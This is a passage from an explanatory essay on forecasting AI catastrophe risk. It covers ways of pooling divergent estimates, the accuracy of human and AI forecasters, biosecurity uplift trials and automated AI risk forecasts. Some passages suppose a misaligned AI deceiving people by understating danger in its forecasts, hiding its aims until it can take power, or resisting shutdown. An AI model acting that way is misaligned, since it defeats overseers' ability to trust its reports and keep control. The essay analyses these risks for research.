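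The best measurements concern cyberattacks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), researchers have built nine models of cybersecurity risk that estimate the damage without AI and then how much AI adds. AI can affect the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often they succeed, and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $5 million of damage per success, for an annual total of $100 million. If AI increases the number of groups by a fifth, the attacks per group by half, and the success rate from 2% to 3%, the total rises to $270 million.

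Measurement covers only part of the calculation. Past incidents can supply the baseline, but reports of damage vary widely and seldom record whether the attackers used AI. Standard tests show how well an AI system solves hacking problems under controlled conditions, but experts must still estimate what a higher score means for real attacks. Some researchers use AI models to simulate these experts, which is cheaper but relies on AI to judge the danger from AI.

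Loss of control has no past catastrophes to count and no standard list of steps like the one security researchers use for cyberattacks. Measured trends in AI ability can inform Carlsmith's first premise, investment and sales can inform the second, and tests of model behaviour give some evidence on the third. Forecasters have only their judgment to estimate the chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage, and the chance that people then fail to stop them. Those are also the two premises on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most about what would happen.

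## How to combine estimates that differ a hundredfold

Anyone who needs a single probability has to combine the estimates of people who disagree. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group's final median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. The choice of method matters more here than any one forecaster's view. If 22 people were split evenly between the two figures, one person switching sides would move the arithmetic mean by less than a percentage point.

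### The main pooling rules

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order of size. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. For estimates of 20% and 0.12%, it is (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. With two estimates, the rule multiplies the odds and takes the square root (with n estimates, the nth root):

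√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Converting back to a probability gives 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%.

Extremising pushes a pooled estimate away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.0173 become 0.0023, and the estimate falls from 1.7% to 0.23%.

The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the median of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. It would also be about 10% for 22 people split evenly between those two estimates, though none of them gave that figure. One more sceptic would lower it to 0.12%, and one more concerned participant would raise it to 20%. The median is therefore a poor summary of a group with two camps of similar size.

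### People with separate evidence

Suppose two people have no idea how a coin is biased, and each sees it land heads once. Each should then give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, their pooled estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, they have seen two heads between them and their pooled estimate should be 3/4, which averaging can't produce. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this example to explain why averaging suits overlapping evidence and extremising suits separate evidence.

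In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who each watch 100 different tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30, and each then assigns a probability to every possible bias of the coin. Pooling these probabilities geometrically gives the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Those beliefs are centred in the right place but are too uncertain, because the pair have seen 200 tosses between them. Pooling arithmetically does worse, leaving one peak near 30% and another near 70%, although the combined evidence suggests the coin is fair.

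Individual forecasters also tend to hedge because of what they don't know, even when the group as a whole knows more. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that averaged forecasts match reality better after being moved towards 0 or 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in a model where forecasters hold different information, a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to help than to harm.

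How far to push, and in which direction, depends on where people started. If two people begin with the same probability and then gather independent evidence, the correct rule is

combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / starting odds

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both arrive at 25%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined estimate is 10%. If both started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined estimate is 50%. For estimates of 20% and 0.12%, a shared starting point of 10% gives a combined estimate of 0.27%, and a starting point of 1% gives 2.9%. The geometric mean is correct only if both people started at about 1.7%.

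*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore recommends including the starting probability in the pooling rule. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) similarly recommends pushing an average away from what forecasters would expect before seeing any evidence, which need not be 50%. This makes a large difference for rare events. If the starting probability of catastrophe were 0.1%, the pooled 1.7% would already be far above it, and extremising away from 0.1% by the same power of 1.5 would raise the estimate to 6.7%. Extremising away from 50% lowers it to 0.23%. Nobody can say which correction is right, because there is no agreed starting probability for an AI catastrophe.

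### Rival views of the world

The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when people are working from incompatible pictures of the world and one of them is roughly right. If each picture has a 50% chance of being the right one, the overall probability is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% = 10.06%

This follows from the rules of probability, but the weights are still a matter of judgment. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right should put the risk at 2.1%. Using the geometric mean, 1.7%, amounts to giving that group an 8% chance of being right.

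*Average probabilities, not log odds* also points out that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling the figures to total 100% fixes this, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

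Defenders of the geometric mean argue that it handles new evidence consistently. If both groups agree that a discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds also double, whether the estimates are pooled before or after the discovery. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 18.3% and pooling afterwards gives 16.8%. But this discrepancy disappears if people also give more weight, as they should, to the group that had considered the discovery more likely.

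### Extreme answers

The rules give the most different results when one estimate is very close to zero. The table shows what happens to the results if the lower estimate drops from 0.12% to one in a billion.

| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | 20% and one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | 10.00% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.0016% |
| Geometric mean, extremised by a power of 1.5 | 0.23% | 0.000006% |

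If the second person has excellent evidence that the event is nearly impossible, the arithmetic mean ignores most of it. If that person is merely overconfident, the geometric mean gives one bad answer too much influence, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one very high answer can dominate it. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, and the median is one in 100 million. The median is the most robust of the three when a few answers are careless, because moving an extreme answer further out doesn't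 affect it.

### Performance on resolved questions

The best evidence from resolved questions favours the geometric mean of odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. An extremised geometric mean, which moves the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, had the best Brier score, and the plain version beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. However, the researchers chose how much to extremise after the outcomes were known, so the extremised version looks better than it would have in advance.

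A later comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus found smaller differences. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122, where lower is better. With equal weights, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula. Extremising by a power of 1.5 improved the logarithmic score, but a power of 2.5 made it worse. Metaculus forecasters had also become much less underconfident since 2020, so a correction that fitted their old forecasts could make new ones overconfident.

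Neither comparison can settle how to pool 20% and 0.12%. The Metaculus data included only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so an estimate of 0.12% could not appear in them. A fair test would need many questions on which skilled forecasters disagreed a hundredfold. Among 100 such questions, the arithmetic mean would predict about ten events and the geometric mean about two. Even that test would show only which rule works for ordinary rare events, and forecasters may disagree about AI for different reasons.

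### Froolow's simulation

Pooling also matters when people estimate a chain of steps. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who writes as Froolow, adapted Carlsmith's chain and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in existential risk. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would be invented, they gave a probability for each of six further steps towards permanent human disempowerment by an out-of-control AI. The question had no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

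Froolow argued that this calculation hides how uncertain each step is. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study why humans have seen no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result represented one possible version of our world.

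About half of these simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The distribution is lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product small, even when the others are high. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result. Froolow's headline figure, the geometric mean of odds across all the simulated worlds, was 1.6%.

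The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in an Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which average a decision needs

Readers objected that 1.6% cannot be the probability of catastrophe if the simulated worlds are taken at face value, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The arithmetic mean over all the worlds, which is the fair price for a bet, was about 9.7%.

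The choice of average can change a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a $50 billion precaution would certainly prevent it, and the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the two estimates from 2023. The expected loss without the precaution is about $101 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would calculate an expected loss of only $17 billion and decide against it.

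The arithmetic mean also shows that Froolow's estimate fell because of the choice of averages, not because of uncertainty about the steps. When the computer draws each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, however widely the answers vary. The original 18.7% was higher because Froolow had averaged the answers to each step using the geometric mean of odds. With arithmetic means, the product is also about 9.7%. The further drop to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean across the worlds.

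Froolow replied that either average was defensible and that the spread mattered more than either. He compared the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician did terrible work. If that electrician wired the house, it has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise the chance is 1%. Finding out who did the wiring would help a buyer decide what to do more than knowing the average risk would. In the survey, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, so Froolow recommended more research on containment.

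This is a good argument for research. In the $1 trillion example, learning which world we live in would let us buy the precaution only when the risk was 20%. The expected cost would fall from $50 billion to $25.6 billion, so the information would be worth up to $24.4 billion. If both worlds had a 10% risk, the information would be worth nothing. But until someone does the research, we still need the arithmetic mean to decide.

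Differences between respondents may also be a poor guide to what research could discover. Someone who gives containment a 50% chance might think the outcome depends on luck, or might think containment is either easy or almost impossible but not know which. Research could resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, and the survey did not distinguish between the two.

### Correlated opinion

The simulation also treated a respondent's answers to different steps as unrelated. In practice, people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking one of the two people's answers at random for each step gives a mean of 2.6%. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean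 was 17.3%, compared with 9.7% for the mixed answers. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* lists correlation between the steps among its main weaknesses.

Opinions are also correlated between people, because people read the same essays, talk to the same colleagues and learn from the same data. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, averaging n people's estimates is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

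n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other provide about as much information as ten independent forecasters, and at a correlation of 0.5 they provide only as much as two. This applies to both sceptics and worried people, and probably even more to AI models trained on much of the same text.

An average of forecasts can change without new evidence, because it depends on how many people hold each view. If ten people say 20% and ten say 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%. If one of the people who said 20% then writes an essay that contains no new evidence, and it persuades another 30 people to adopt that figure, the mean rises to 16%.

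Shared information also weakens the case for extremising. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* finds that making the pooled estimate less extreme can be better when forecasters share enough information.

The two groups in the 2023 study still disagreed after sharing their arguments, mainly about their starting assumptions. Their estimates therefore seem to reflect rival views of the world more than separate bodies of evidence. This makes an arithmetic mean with stated weights more suitable than a geometric mean, and there is little reason to extremise the result.

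### Reporting divided opinion

A pooled figure of 10% could come from a group in which everyone says 10%, or from one in which half say 20% and half say almost zero. A summary should give the spread of answers, and say whether they form clusters, before it gives any average. The median is the middle respondent's estimate, and the arithmetic mean is the probability that someone who trusted every respondent equally should use when betting. Giving both, with the share of people above a few thresholds such as 1% and 10%, lets readers see how much a minority of high answers affects the mean. The summary should also explain how the organisers chose the respondents and how much the respondents had discussed the question with each other. Publishing the individual answers would let others try combining them differently.

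## How accurate the forecasters have been, and what that can show

When forecasters disagree, it seems reasonable to trust whoever has been right more often. Some questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers, and AI models with good records on ordinary questions have begun to forecast catastrophes too.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. These 38 covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily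 be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
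| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models produced all four outcomes. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1, the product of the four separate ratios.

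Experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to specialists' optimism about their own technology, which proved justified for AI but not for climate technology.

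Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 participants, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time, so a weak link is still possible. In 2022, the participants who best predicted others' answers had given lower estimates of the risk, but the outcomes so far do not provide the same support for low estimates.

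Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

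### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Later forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts came closer. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

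Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expected faster AI progress than most but still underestimated it. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

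Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and many of them measure the same underlying trend. He also reviewed several end-of-year forecasts in October, when they could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. That timing tends to make underestimates look more common than they are, though it can't explain misses as large as those in mathematics.

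Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* avoids the timing problem by scoring forecasts for 2025 after the year ended. Most of the 421 forecasters were junior, and as a group they were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research, too high on a test of software engineering, and too low on tests of hacking and computer use. They expected annualised revenue at three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

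People worried about AI can evidently forecast its progress well. But survey respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the survey does not show that expecting a rapid transformation makes people more accurate.

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress, not too little. A forecaster who now adds a few years of progress to every estimate to correct for past underestimates could therefore overshoot if progress slows.

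### From underestimated progress to underestimated danger

People who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated the danger. That would follow only if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely and the same people have not overestimated how much harm a given level of ability would cause.

Most forecasters on the institute's expert panel seem to accept the first premise. The panel's median probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 5% overall and 10% if progress up to 2030 was rapid. Someone who held both views and then became certain of rapid progress should double their estimate. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work by 2100, and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Faster progress might lead them to expect such AI sooner, but it gives them little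 reason to change their estimate of the risk this century.

Two studies of biological risk test the second premise and support opposite conclusions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI would not reach that standard until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The inference works here because the experts had stated in advance how much this ability would raise the risk.

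The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared predictions by 77 superforecasters and experts with the results of a laboratory trial. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to have access to AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the rest to have only the internet. The median forecast was that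 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI.

After seeing the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A larger change would have been hard to justify, since only about four novices succeeded with AI and five without it, and a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit from AI.

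Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test, but overestimated how much AI models from about the same period would help people in a laboratory in the same field. Underestimating test scores is therefore good evidence that a forecaster's dates for new abilities are too late. It is weak evidence about how much harm those abilities will do, unless the forecaster has already stated how test scores and harm are connected.

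### Why rare events resist scoring

Direct scoring would avoid this problem, but it needs a great many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. Whenever a disaster fails to happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome 99.9% and the second had given it 99%. Each non-event therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Starting from even odds, the number of non-events needed to reach 20 to 1 is

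n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

The chance of seeing no disasters in 331 questions is 72% if the right probability for each is 0.1%, and 3.6% if it is 1%, so that result would favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions had been of this kind, with no disasters, they would have favoured it by only 1.4 to 1. A single disaster would shift the odds tenfold towards the higher forecast, and it would take another 254 questions without one to cancel that out.

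The questions must also be independent. Asking whether each of 331 AI systems will cause a disaster this year would not be enough if they all relied on the same safety method, because one flaw could make many of them fail together.

Short runs of questions also reward people who dismiss rare events altogether. If 38 disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 68% chance that none of them did. If none did, someone who had answered 0% every time would get a perfect Brier score and beat someone who had correctly answered 1%. This partly explains why the rule of assuming no change did so well in the tournament.

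It takes fewer questions to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate when their forecasts are further apart. If one gave each of 14 independent events a 0.12% chance, the other gave each a 20% chance, and none of them happened, the result would favour the first by more than 20 to 1. But the two sides in the 2023 study gave those probabilities for a single event, an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If it doesn't happen, that will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

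### Smaller harms as early indicators

Smaller harms from AI happen often enough that we can count them. Seismologists estimate the frequency of great earthquakes partly from small ones, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. If AI disasters followed a similar pattern, we could use records of minor ones to help estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

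Two forecasters might agree that one in 10,000 AI incidents with at least 50 deaths would grow into a global catastrophe. One expects five such incidents a year, which implies an annual catastrophe risk of 0.05%. The other expects one every 20 years, which implies 0.0005%. If incidents occur independently, a year without one would be about 140 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, but it would be no evidence of whether their shared estimate of one in 10,000 was right.

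The expert panel's forecasts include several indicators of this kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought that if AI caused a major harm event by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked every year. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in such losses. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion respectively.

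Experiments can also serve as indicators before anyone is hurt. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that the laboratory trial was repeated and that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Because they stated in advance how much this result would change their estimates, they could use the results of a new trial to update them.

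The relationship between small and large harms may change over time. If smaller disasters led to protective rules, the risk of catastrophe could fall after a rise in incidents. An AI system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to take power would make no minor attempts first, so a long period without small incidents would be more reassuring about cyberattacks or infrastructure failures than about a deliberate takeover.

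### ForecastBench

AI models are much easier to test than people because they can forecast thousands of events without tiring. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the models' accuracy with that of superforecasters and the public. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark uses only questions whose outcomes are still unknown, so no model can have learned the answers in training. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

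In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Across all questions, the p-value for the gap between it and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The data therefore do not show a difference in accuracy, though one may exist.

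The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer ones. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Some of its forecasters add, in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the many data-heavy questions and repeated attempts give AI an advantage, and that AI is weaker where data are sparse. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the institute itself lists the old baseline as a limitation.

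*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters were all human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

Good scores on market questions may not carry over to questions without a market. ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant could therefore match the best forecasters on these questions by repeating the market price, but no comparable price exists for a catastrophe in 2100.

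### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook on 11 September 2026 to apply AI forecasting to catastrophes. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The project publishes the median of the four forecasts and repeats the exercise weekly.

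In these questions, a global catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe only if AI is its proximate cause. The models gave the following forecasts on 10 September 2026. The expert panel gave its figures in May and June, in response to a similar question.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe: models | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | | 0.04% | |
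| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' estimate of the risk from AI is three times the experts'. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5% for other causes in the models' forecasts and 2.2% in the experts'. Subtracting medians works only roughly, but the result suggests that the models' forecasts are higher mainly because of AI.

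The models also forecast that the risk will rise soon. They put it at 0.01% for the first 12 months and at an average of about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030. Testing that rise by counting catastrophes would run into the problem described above, because even at 0.14% a year there would most likely be none for centuries.

For 2050, the four models' individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the ensemble draws on the training methods of only two companies. A median of four answers can also move noticeably when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing has happened in the world. Readers can therefore interpret a change in the dashboard's figure more easily if they can see which models produced it.

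Besides catastrophes, the project forecasts whether the total harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI will reach certain thresholds. Each threshold can be met through deaths, illness or economic damage. For example, one can be met by 100,000 deaths or by $220 billion in losses, so a forecast that cyberattacks will reach it could come true without 100,000 deaths.

The models also forecast how the risk depends on AI ability. They predicted a median score of 176 for the best AI system on the index in March 2027. Each model then assumed a higher score, which it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, and forecast the risk again. The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. Experts' estimates for 2030 differed more than twelvefold between slow and rapid progress, but those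 scenarios describe very different worlds, whereas the models assumed a modest surprise over six months.

### How far to trust an AI forecaster

Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expected the models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

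Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a government what a policy would achieve. If AI scores higher than expected in March, fiercer competition between companies might be the reason, and that competition could itself make them careless. The risk would then be higher in worlds with better AI, but holding back the AI without reducing the competition might lower the risk less than the forecast suggests. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the result differs. They can't do this in the real world, so they have to assume that skill in the game carries over.

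AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI progress, as have the best human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One failure proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and some experts told Alexander that there was no special problem to explain. But the errors have repeatedly been in the same direction. If the AI systems' forecasts of AI progress are still too low, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe may be too low for the same reason, though the same doubts apply about whether greater ability would lead to harm.

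Agreement among the models is only weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. The middle 90% of the answers that Kauk collected from 241 models lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while AI researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, but their estimates were no higher. Published estimates in the training data may explain much of this agreement, and the models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook can also find such estimates online. A well-known human forecast could therefore influence those models both in training and while they research the question.

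Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) put the risk at 7%, and one priced at $16 put it at 13.2%. Models that reasoned longer gave nearly the same best estimate but a higher upper limit. The better models may assess AI's abilities more realistically, or they may have learned more from the writing of people who worry about AI. Kauk proposes training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change.

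An AI model's forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe may also be biased. Companies train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, which may affect the probability a model gives. A misaligned model might have a reason to understate the danger. Its record on elections and share prices would not reveal this, because it could answer those questions honestly and still mislead people about catastrophe, where nobody can score its forecasts. AI forecasts of catastrophe would then be least reliable when the risk was highest.

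## The argument that the probability is too large to neglect

Nobody can yet score enough forecasts of catastrophe to show whose are right. Some people argue that this lack of evidence rules out a very low probability, because being almost certain that something won't happen requires evidence too. If this is correct, people who disagree over whether the risk is 1% or 20% can still agree that it is higher than one in a million. Others take the same lack of evidence as a reason to ignore all the forecasts.

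### The argument in four premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems more capable than people may well exist soon.
2. Nobody has shown how to control such systems reliably.
3. Nobody can rule out every route from a failure of control to mass death.
4. A very low probability of catastrophe would therefore need strong evidence, which nobody has.

A philosopher's blog post, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, makes a similar argument with modest figures. Its premises are that there is at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.

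A commenter rejected the 1%, arguing that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade and that current language models can't identify the abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. The philosopher replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress than in an average one. Another commenter started from a 25% chance of advanced AI within a century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and divided the figure for the next decade by five, which still left 0.5%. Progress in 2026 has made the first premise easier to accept.

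Few people dispute the second premise as a description of the present, though many expect researchers to solve the problem in time. The third premise is easy to accept because it requires only that killing everyone is possible. Doing so would be hard because, as *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments, and people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

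The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise, which moves from "nobody can rule this out" to "this is not very unlikely". Present systems provide little of the evidence needed to support that step. Scribner reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control. It would first have to become much better at planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, and developers might create these abilities later. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect experiments usually require building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if there is one.

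### The mixture bound

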